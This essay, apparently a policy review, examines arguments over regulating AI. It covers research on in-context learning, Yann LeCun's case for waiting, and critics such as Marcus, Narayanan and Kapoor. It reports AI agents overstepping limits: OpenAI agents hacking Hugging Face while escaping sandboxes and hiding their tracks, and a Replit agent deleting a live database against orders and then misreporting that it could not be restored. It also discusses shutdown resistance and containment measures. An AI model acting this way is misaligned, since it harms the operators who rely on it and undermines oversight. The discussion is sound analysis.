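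The account is meant as a middle position between the view that models are "stochastic parrots", which merely string likely words together, and the view that advanced reasoning emerges with size. Against the first view, Bonial and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave a model film reviews with the positive and negative labels swapped, or replaced with "Foo" and "Bar". The model could learn the new labels from the examples and apply them to further reviews, which a system that only repeated familiar associations would not do.

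They argue against the second view partly on the basis of another study from Bath and Darmstadt. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether in-context learning is memory or a general procedure. The study used Pythia, a family of research models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and some Llama models with up to 8 billion. In the simplest test, a model reads a random string of tokens followed by a target token, then some unrelated tokens, then the first string again, and has to produce the target. Because the strings are random, the model is very unlikely to have memorised them. Every model with 410 million parameters or more still got at least 93 per cent right.

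But the ability was fragile. When Niu and colleagues inserted ten random tokens into the pattern, a different ten each time it appeared, the largest Pythia model's accuracy fell from 99.9 to 71 per cent. The same model got 22 per cent right when the examples showed that the answer was always the second of four words, although it did well when the answer was the first or last word. Accuracy also dropped when the strings contained rarer tokens. A true algorithm, like long division, works the same way whatever the inputs. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but remains tied to the statistics of the training data.

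If the account is right, performance should fall when a task takes an unfamiliar form, even if its underlying logic is unchanged. Bonial and colleagues find this in Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking coloured blocks. Untrained people solved 78 per cent of the problems, while GPT-4 solved at most 35.6 per cent. When researchers replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words, GPT-4 solved none without an example and 2 per cent with one. Performance should also depend heavily on how well known a test is. Models can pass the famous Sally-Anne test, in which a child must say where Sally will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. They did much worse at spotting a social blunder in a short story, where the best model scored 0.4 and children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82.

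These scores come from older models, and newer ones do much better on many reasoning tests. Bonial and colleagues reply that the weakness on unfamiliar variants persists in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two early "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before answering. They add that these steps can contain errors and still lead to the right answer, which suggests to them that the steps guide the model towards a solution but are not the reasoning that produces it.

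They also describe what would count as evidence of a higher level of reasoning. A model would have to succeed at a task where memory of the training data is not the likely explanation and extrapolation guided by the prompt could not explain the success. Researchers can meet the first condition in simple tasks by using random strings, but it is harder to meet in realistic tasks because companies keep their training data secret. The second condition is a more serious problem because almost any success can be described afterward as extrapolation from something on the web. To make the account testable, its supporters would have to say in advance how far extrapolation can reach. Without such a limit, the account is compatible with anything a new model does, including something dangerous, so it gives no assurance that a dangerous ability won't appear.

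### What the experiments can support about the systems of 2026

The largest model in the 2025 experiments had 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth of GPT-3's 175 billion. Using smaller models was reasonable because the comparison requires a base model that researchers can tune themselves, and tuning 90 large models would be very expensive. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 shows the kind of behaviour that other researchers have called emergent.

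But results from small models are weak evidence that large ones will not gain unexpected abilities. In the three-digit addition example, a study that stopped at 13 billion parameters would have missed most of the improvement in the full-sized GPT-3. The group could answer that the full-sized model was using the same mechanism more powerfully. That may well be true, but premise 4 requires a limit on the score, and the mechanism would then set no obvious one.

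Niu and colleagues come closest to making this case. They tested copies of the Pythia models saved at different points in training and found that the disadvantage with rarer tokens shrank at first and then levelled off. Because the pattern was similar across model sizes, they regard it as inherent to in-context learning and think further scaling would not remove it. This inference is reasonable for copying strings of tokens, but it may not carry over to tasks that matter for safety, since a dangerous subject can be well covered in the training data.

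Their results on timing are mixed. In-context learning improved gradually and predictably on the more complex tasks, which would give people time to react. But the copying ability appeared abruptly, between steps 512 and 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and the jump remained when they used a finer-grained measure than right or wrong. Niu and colleagues suggest that saving copies of the model more often might have revealed a smoother rise. Even a smooth rise supports premise 4 only if someone is measuring the ability.

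The group's standard for advanced reasoning also excludes abilities that developers train on purpose. Bonial and colleagues say that a model trained to play chess does not show the general reasoning they have in mind, even if it beats every human. This makes sense in a study of emergence, but it means that a model could become expert at finding software flaws through reinforcement learning without counting as evidence against their view. Anyone relying on a model's inability for safety would also have to test for trained skills, as Clymer and colleagues require.

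The largest gap concerns agents, because none of the experiments gave a model tools, stored notes or a loop in which to act. The revised position paper also excludes agents and tool-using systems from its claims. Bonial and colleagues expect that anyone who reports advanced reasoning in an agent will first have to rule out context-directed extrapolation. That test would show how the agent works, but an operator who has given an agent access to a company's servers also needs to know what it can do there, which these studies don't measure.

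### From the findings to policy

The broadest policy conclusion is in the University of Bath's press release, which says models "remain inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and are highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. The experiments are most relevant to the claim of predictability, which they give some support, and much less relevant to the claim of safety. The tests in the January 2025 study cover reading, logic, arithmetic, translation and similar skills, and none measures whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

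In the same release, Tayyar Madabushi dismissed a narrower worry, that a model might act in some new and dangerous way without warning. The group's evidence is most relevant to that scenario, in which a language model on its own develops plans that nobody asked for. It also fits his objection, which was only to regulation based on existential threats. Gurevych similarly said that evidence does not support the emergence of the complex thinking skills associated with specific threats, and that research should turn to other risks.

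In his policy post, he opposes banning language models outright, partly because they help people who write in a second language. He considers mass-produced fake news the most pressing danger and suggests that social platforms could limit the reach of posts that verified sources don't support, though he acknowledges that this raises a difficulty for free speech. He argues that policy should deal with threats like this, because attention to hypothetical threats for which there is no evidence could divert effort from existing ones. He allows that a completely different technology might one day pose an existential threat, but sees no sign that this is likely.

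Part of this argument is about priorities, and that part is sensible where the same officials and budgets would have to serve both purposes. It is weaker where one measure serves both, as when a company tests a model before release for help with fraud and with weapons. The other part depends on the claim that there is no evidence of a larger threat. That lack of evidence would be informative to a legislator if researchers had tested the most capable systems for dangerous abilities, made a serious effort to bring those abilities out, and found nothing. Experiments that give ordinary language tests to small open models are much less informative.

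Bonial and colleagues are more cautious than the press release. They commend developers and policymakers for preparing for a range of advances in AI, and they do not claim that all future AI will be harmless. They want preparations to start from a realistic account of where models' abilities come from. In the revised paper, they also recommend human review of high-impact decisions. This fits their theory, since a model that extrapolates from the wrong patterns will produce a fluent but false answer, and someone needs to catch the error before a bank or hospital acts on it.

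## The policy case that rules should wait for more capable systems

The best-known advocate of waiting is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to build AMI Labs, which works on a different kind of AI. Like the Bath and Darmstadt researchers, he doubts that language models will ever reason as people do. He also argues that making rules too early has drawbacks.

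The case for waiting rests as much on how little is known about future systems as on the safety of current ones. A law against dangerous machines has to describe them, and nobody has a design for one. Legislators who write rules now must guess what to require, and if they guess badly, small companies and open research will suffer most. Engineers will build weaker versions first and learn how they fail, and legislators can then require whatever has worked. If all this is right, waiting does little harm and produces better rules. LeCun makes these points in interviews, though he has not set out the case in this form.

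### LeCun's statements from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, LeCun told the Financial Times that the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. CoinGeek reports that in the interview he compared regulating AI to regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s, some 15 years before the first jet flew. He also said that current models could not plan or really reason. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* quotes his objection that "regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive", which leaves room for rules on products. Gizmodo's summary of his view, "AI is too dumb to regulate now", is cruder than what he said.

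By 2026 he credited the models with considerably more ability. In June he called them superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In The Korea Times' October report *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he says they excel at coding and mathematics because both involve predictable sequences. But he still thinks they are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as he told an audience at Sciences Po, a Paris university, on 16 September. His evidence is now mostly about the physical world. He says no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and no car can fully drive itself, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

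Yann LeCun said in an interview for Fortune that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). An Italian account of the same interview reports that he is more worried about regulatory capture (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*). This happens when dominant companies influence the rules in ways that protect their position and keep smaller rivals out.

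In three years, LeCun raised his estimate of what language models can do but barely changed his view of regulation. These positions can be consistent because some of his reasons depend on the view that only human-like intelligence would justify the rules he opposes, while others have little to do with capability.

### Missing capability

LeCun's explanation for what the models lack is that they learn from text. In TIME's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk*, an interview from January 2024, he compares a model's training data with what a four-year-old has seen. A large model trains on about 10 trillion tokens of roughly two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second:

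Text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

Sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁷ bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the text contains, even though a person would need 170,000 years to read the text. LeCun concludes that AI systems need to learn "world models" largely by watching. These models predict how a situation will develop and how an action will change it.

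The calculation counts bytes, not useful information. Much of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, while text condenses what millions of people have learned. The comparison still gives some support to LeCun's claim that models understand the physical world poorly. It is much less relevant to computer crime, because the tools and the targets are code, and he accepts that models can code.

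According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), a French report of the Sciences Po event, LeCun thinks that only an AI superior to humans could bring about the dangers that Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes. He expects such an AI eventually, but not within three years. He also considers widespread cyberattacks or bioterrorism directed by a superhuman AI unrealistic in the short term. These claims correspond to premises 2 and 4. Three years is less time than the European Union's AI Act took to get from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. LeCun may expect a much longer wait, but a legislature that wanted rules in place by the earliest date he allows would have to start now.

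The comparison with jets is right that nobody in 1925 could have written useful rules for jet engines. But governments regulated aviation before jets arrived. In 1926 the United States Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which introduced federal licences for pilots and certificates for the propeller aircraft of the day. When jet airliners came into service in the 1950s, officials had decades of experience to draw on. This history supports LeCun's advice not to regulate machines that don't exist, but it also suggests regulating current machines.

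Aircraft also spread slowly, and an authority can ground them after a crash. Nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has put it online for anyone to download. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 on this point. That report also found that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Benchmarks may be a poor guide to dangerous abilities, but if the gap for those abilities is similar, one that first appears in a closed model could be freely available well before a legislature that waited for it could pass a law.

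Amodei made a related objection in June 2025, when the United States Senate was considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. According to Fortune (2025), he thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". Someone who thinks his two-year forecast is far too short can still accept the second point, because a ten-year moratorium is safe only if nothing dangerous appears in that time.

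LeCun's doubts are also about language models, whereas a law may cover AI in general. His startup, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in early 2026 to build world models. In Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he hopes for systems that can plan, reason and "perhaps" go "all the way to human intelligence", though not next year. Alliancy remarks that these seem to be the systems to worry about. If these systems work as designed, premise 3 will be false for them.

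### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

LeCun's second reason would apply even if models had the capabilities they now lack. He expects machines to surpass people in most areas and sees no threat in it, because intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", as Gizmodo quotes him. If the smartest people wanted to dominate others, he argues, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful.

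Einstein's example shows that high intelligence need not come with a wish for power. Many people who fear advanced AI agree, since they think a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. They worry that a system told to finish a job might resist being switched off because it can't finish the job once it is off. Einstein's lack of ambition is little evidence against this. An ambitious person could also misuse a machine that has no ambitions of its own. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* notes that critics of Meta's open models feared this kind of misuse, including cyber warfare and bioterrorism.

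### Safety through engineering

LeCun also believes that engineers will make AI safe as they develop it. In June 2023 he called it "just preposterous" that people might accidentally build a superintelligence that escapes before they realise what has happened. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying that this is "not the way anything works in the world". He told TIME that researchers would have to build simpler forms of intelligence, such as a cat's, before human intelligence, which would give engineers weaker systems to practise on. He has also suggested building "moral character" into the machines, to govern them as laws govern people.

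This is a reasonable account of how many technologies became safe, but it doesn't address the case for rules, which is about whether companies under commercial pressure will do what their engineers are able to do. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, it would have been useful for an outside inspector to check the sandboxes. The laws that govern people, which LeCun uses as a comparison, are also enforced by police and courts.

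Learning from failure works only while the failures are small enough to recover from. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October 2026, points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds assume that a company can pay for harm afterwards. Nobody can do that for a catastrophe, so the article calls for licences and independent tests before deployment. It starts from the AI companies' own warnings, which will not persuade LeCun, but it does show that his engineering argument needs good grounds for thinking that early failures will be mild.

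### Regulatory capture and open models

In October 2023, LeCun accused Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying". Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he foresaw a "catastrophe" in which a few companies would control AI.

Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for months of testing and to monitor how people use its models. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can comply. A start-up may not be able to afford the tests, and a group that publishes its model's parameters cannot monitor people who run the model on their own computers. Those developers drop out, and the companies that remain face less competition.

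A person who sincerely fears AI can help pass a law that benefits a company with other motives. The investor Marc Andreessen has applied to AI an analogy from the economic historian Bruce Yandle, in which Baptists support a ban on alcohol out of conviction while bootleggers support it because it brings them customers.

The accusation came up again in November 2025, after Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, and LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had also accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A year later LeCun wrote that Amodei had exaggerated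 the dangers since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal". Amodei had already said in July 2026 that Anthropic never advocated such a ban, and had described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

Anthropic's motives don't determine how large the danger is, and LeCun has interests too. Meta's strategy relied on open models while he worked there, and his new company competes with the makers of language models for money and talent. His account of the motive also fits a little awkwardly with his remark to Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both claims can be true if the warnings put off customers but impress legislators, though relying on that would be a considerable risk for a company.

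LeCun's positive case for openness rests on its benefits, not on anyone's motives. In Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025), he argues that rival countries would still obtain restricted research after a delay, while the country restricting it would lose outside contributions. He also expects AI to mediate everything people do online, and wants them to be able to choose among assistants with different biases, as they do among newspapers. These benefits are real, and a law that ended open publication would sacrifice them.

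But the capture objection goes too far as an argument against all rules. Legislators can exempt small developers, apply the strictest duties only to models with dangerous abilities, and have independent experts write the tests. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares LeCun's distrust of the companies but concludes that regulation is needed and should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI.

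Even carefully drafted rules can conflict with publishing a model openly. Amodei told a Senate hearing in 2023 that once a developer releases a model in an uncontrolled way, "it's entirely out of your hands". Any rule that requires a developer to keep control of a model after release therefore amounts to a ban on publishing it. Whether that ban is justified depends on what the particular model can do. Banning the publication of a harmless model would be a pointless loss, but the case for a ban is much stronger if the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

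### Regulating applications instead of models

At Sciences Po, LeCun wanted governments to regulate AI's applications, such as those in health and transport, under existing rules. The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar case in November 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2023). He thought reckless deployment of harmful applications and monopolistic behaviour by some language model providers might need regulation, but that capping the size of models made no more sense than capping the size of databases. California's SB 1047 would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, was among the opponents who argued in 2024 for regulating uses instead of models.

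There are good reasons to regulate applications rather than model size. The same model can summarise a novel or suggest a dose of insulin, and a medical regulator knows far more about insulin dosing than the model's developer does. Rules on applications also don't require anyone to settle whether models reason, since a wrong dose is harmful either way. And a limit on size can quickly become outdated, because better methods allow smaller models to do what only large ones could do before.

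Regulating applications works best where somebody already answers to a regulator, as a hospital or an airline does. Someone who downloads a model to help make a pathogen has no licence to revoke. An agent can also do damage while its developer is still testing it, before it has any application, as OpenAI's agents did. In such cases, only the developer can act in advance. Chollet's comparison of models with databases assumes that models are passive, which becomes less true as companies connect them to tools. A legislature could regulate applications and also place a few duties on the developers of the most capable models.

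### The White House after GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, and many people found it less impressive than they had expected. Two White House officials responded by arguing that fears of rapid progress had been mistaken. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

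How reasonable this is depends on what "imminent" means. A modest release from a leading company was fair evidence that AGI would not arrive within a few months. It proved little about the next five years, which is the sort of period a law has to cover, and models have continued to improve since. Krishnan did not name a rule to drop or delay in that remark, but if AGI is a harmful distraction, preparing for it is presumably a low priority.

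Sacks made a more careful argument in a post headed "A best case scenario for AI?", which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints in full. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote, because they had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a superintelligence. He observed instead that the leading models had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking one another and that models were specialising. He also praised "strong improvement" across the top companies and allowed that the situation "could change".

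Sacks's reasoning is logically valid. If a rapid take-off were under way, one company would be pulling ahead, and none was. But in most forecasts of a rapid take-off, it begins only when AI systems can do most AI research themselves. Until then, both Sacks and the people he criticised would expect companies to stay close together, so the clustering he saw in 2025 is weak evidence about what happens later.

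A slow take-off can still be dangerous. Sacks quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expects a balance of power among many people using many models. That balance would make it harder for a single system or company to dominate, but it offers less protection against a criminal or terrorist, who needs only one model that will help. If five companies' models reach a dangerous ability within months of each other, how easily people can misuse it depends on the company with the weakest safeguards.

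Sacks also wrote that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", so people have to prompt them heavily and check their output. Like Tayyar Madabushi's point about instructions, this counts against the fear of a machine with its own plans, but hardly against the fear of misuse. Sacks feared concentrated power, so he wanted more American companies to publish open models. He thought the most likely bad outcome was an alliance of government and corporations that used "Trust & Safety" work for censorship. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* also described the spread of power among competing models as his main point. Sacks' post did not argue against testing models for dangerous abilities or protecting them from theft.

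### If models proved highly capable

If language models, or the world models LeCun hopes to build, turned out to reason and plan as well as people, the comparisons with cats and unbuilt jets would no longer hold, and neither would Krishnan's claim. LeCun's point about dominance would be as plausible as before, but a government would want evidence from the systems themselves, because misjudging the motives of a capable system could do great harm, while the same mistake about one that can't plan does little. The engineering argument would hold only if methods of control had improved along with the models.

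Sacks's argument could also hold, because several companies might reach high capability together. It would fail if one of them then began to pull ahead of the others, and he accepted that there was no guarantee against this.

If models became highly capable, concentrated power would be a more serious worry because control of those models would be worth more. That would strengthen the case against letting a few companies write the rules, but not the case for having no rules, because the market could shrink to a few companies on its own once the investment boom ends, as Sacks acknowledged.

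## The case that limited systems still need safeguards

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's low opinion of language models, and in March 2023 he agreed with him that they are an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. That same week he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. When a colleague asked whether the letter would spread unjustified fears of imminent superintelligence, Marcus replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his opinion of the models had not changed, but that a system can cause serious problems without being superintelligent. He accepts premise 3 for language models but rejects premise 2.

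### Access and intelligence

Marcus distinguishes "AGI risk", the danger that superintelligent machines escape human control, from "MAI risk", the danger from mediocre AI. Mediocre AI makes mistakes, but many people use it and companies connect it to more and more of the world. He argues that power often matters more than intelligence, and that power often depends on access. Someone of modest intelligence with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. Shortly before he wrote this, the start-up Adept raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool.

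The nuclear codes are an extreme example, but the same reasoning applies to ordinary software. The damage a model can do depends partly on which accounts and machines its operator lets it use, and the operator can restrict those without knowing how well the model reasons. The example doesn't show whether anyone would give a mediocre model dangerous access, which depends on how much people trust it.

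Marcus also worried about criminals, citing a new Europol report. It warned that language models could help fraudsters write convincing phishing messages and imitate a particular person's style, and could help terrorists gather information. Marcus then imagined terrorism and mass propaganda leading to nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen. Europol's findings support only the first part of this scenario, and Marcus admitted that nobody knows how likely the rest is. Some early fears about propaganda have also held up poorly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) note that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened, while the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers.

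Tayyar Madabushi would like policy to address existing harms before hypothetical ones. Marcus distrusts that kind of ranking. He points out that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, and car accidents kill fewer than either, but nobody concludes that doctors should ignore sepsis or that governments should repeal seat-belt laws. His argument is less persuasive when one small agency has to choose which harms to address.

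### How people come to trust unreliable systems

A language model writes its wrong answers in the same confident prose as its right ones. The best-known account of why this misleads people is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. Readers automatically understand text by imagining a writer who meant something by it, even when there is no such writer, so they find more sense in the output than the model put there.

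One of the paper's examples is a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook in 2017. Facebook's software translated this into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. An older system might have produced garbled Hebrew, and the police might then have asked someone to check it, but this mistranslation was fluent and gave them no sign that it was wrong.

The point about trust doesn't depend on the strict claim that models make no use of meaning, which is hard to reconcile with some later experiments, such as those in which models learned swapped labels for film reviews. A model that handles many concepts well can still be wrong, and readers still won't be able to tell from its style.

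People also rely on systems because someone has told them the systems work. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with Brian Russell, one of more than 20,000 people in Michigan whom a state computer system wrongly flagged for unemployment fraud. He had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Raji and colleagues argue that people debating AI ethics and policy too often assume a product works as its seller claims, and go straight to asking whether its use is fair. The failures they list include impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, breakdowns when conditions change after release, and exaggeration by vendors.

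Testing doesn't always reveal such failures. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool seemed accurate when Epic tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, explains that one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In the test data, a prescription often meant that a doctor had already recognised the sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting what somebody already knew, and it lacked that clue for patients nobody had diagnosed.

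A rough calculation shows how a better model can do more harm. Let N be the number of decisions that rely on a model, e its error rate, d the share of errors that people catch, and c the average cost of an error that nobody catches. The total harm is

H = N × e × (1 − d) × c

Greater reliability reduces harm only if people don't relax their checks faster than the model improves. In a hypothetical example, a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and wary staff catch 90 per cent of its errors, so one decision in 100 goes wrong. A better model is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, but the staff have come to trust it and catch only 40 per cent of its errors, so 1.2 decisions in 100 go wrong. They probably use the better model for more decisions too.

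Two cases from 2025 involved language models. In a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank, the claimant's side gave the High Court in London 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The claimant had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. In June the court referred the solicitor to his professional regulator and said that guidance to lawyers was not enough alone. A month later, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

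Neither failure required long-range planning or a goal of the model's own. Both stopped short of catastrophe, partly because someone could detect and undo the error. The court could respond by relying on a duty that lawyers already had, but Replit had to change its software because no rule of professional conduct applies to an agent.

### What these critics want

Marcus has become more pessimistic about safeguards inside the model. In December 2025 he said at a conference that "you can't really align them", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. To align a model is to make it behave as its developers and users intend. As an example, he said that models hallucinate even when told not to, and he blamed their lack of world models. His later post *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic* recalls a warning he and Katie Conrad published in January 2024 that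 guardrails can be too strict or too permissive, and that none so far had avoided both problems. He concluded that society must either curtail language models until a better technology exists or live with the consequences.

Training can have useful effects even if a model remains unreliable and ignores some instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with reducing harmful and biased output and hindering casual criminals. Marcus's conclusion also holds only if safeguards outside the model can't make up for its faults. The separation of Replit's databases is a small example of a safeguard that can, since it protects live data even if the agent disregards its user's instructions.

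Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell want safeguards too, but they objected to the letter that Marcus signed, which had cited their stochastic parrots paper. In a March 2023 statement, they argued that the letter directed attention to imaginary powerful minds and away from what companies were already doing. They named worker exploitation, the use of data taken without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted the law to make developers disclose their training data and model designs, to ensure people know when they are looking at synthetic media, and to hold companies accountable for what their products generate. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) had also asked developers to weigh environmental costs before training a model and to document their data carefully.

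Many safeguards would be reasonable whatever language models could do. A company that underpays the people who label its data treats them badly whether or not the resulting model can reason. The remedies that Raji and colleagues suggest matter more when a product is less capable. They include having people review loan decisions, using consumer protection and product liability law, and requiring evidence that a product works before people's jobs or benefits depend on it.

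### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, both of Princeton University, ask for some of the same measures but do not accept any strong form of premise 3. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan says in Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades, and which people continued to control. They doubt that more capability leads quickly or automatically to more power, meaning the ability to alter the world.

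Several slow steps separate the invention of an AI method from its widespread use. After researchers invent a method, such as the language model, companies build products with it, people and firms decide to adopt those products, and use gradually spreads as organisations change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and the benefits were still hard to find in productivity statistics nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

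That survey is now old, and adoption has been much faster in some occupations. Narayanan told Mounk that AI already writes most code, but that the number of software engineers was still growing because people have to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it. This is reasonable evidence that jobs change more slowly than AI test scores, but not evidence about crime. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse instead depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability.

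They also argue that people can control AI systems without understanding everything the systems do. A person who must approve every action will either slow the system down until it is useless or start approving without looking. Engineers already use many methods that fall between that extreme and leaving everything to the model. An operator can give a system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it for unusual behaviour and build in a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a set limit. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers on share trading. An exchange doesn't need to know how each firm's program works to halt trading when prices fall too far.

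Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, before further measurements ruled out an impact. They also expect organisations to catch dangerous systems early, because a robot that broke traffic laws or stole when told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible would never progress to important work.

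The attack on Hugging Face exposed a weakness in this argument, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. These are substantial corrections, since they had said when restating their thesis a year earlier that risks are realised when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it.

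People who doubt that limited systems need safeguards still think the incidents support their view in one respect. The agents' behaviour became public, and drew a fierce reaction, while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. That is some evidence that warnings come early. But it is weak evidence that there are no better-hidden incidents, because people can only count the ones they have found.

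### Resilience and nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. Governments could do this with export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute the most capable models, or a ban on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor want most policy on catastrophic risk to aim for resilience, which includes steps taken before anything goes wrong.

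A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is advertising shoes or phishing for passwords, because only the attacker knows how the email fits into the larger plan. Training the model to refuse would therefore block many honest users or miss many criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training defend against phishing at the point of attack, whether a person or a machine wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would likewise screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps.

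They group the measures they support by how much each depends on their own view of AI. Many would help in any future:

- protecting institutions such as the free press;
- funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts into government;
- making developers of high-stakes systems disclose more about them;
- requiring reports of harmful incidents and protecting whistleblowers and independent researchers;
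- building early warning systems and helping defenders to use AI.

Other policies, such as releasing open models and spreading authority among several regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

They generally oppose licences for powerful models, bans on open weights, limits on developers' freedom to adapt a model, and removing abilities that have both good and bad uses. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, so they expect capabilities to spread despite restrictions. If everyone relies on a few models, one flaw can affect everyone, as when computer worms spread through Windows machines in the 2000s. Restrictions also leave fewer outside researchers with the access they need to study safety.

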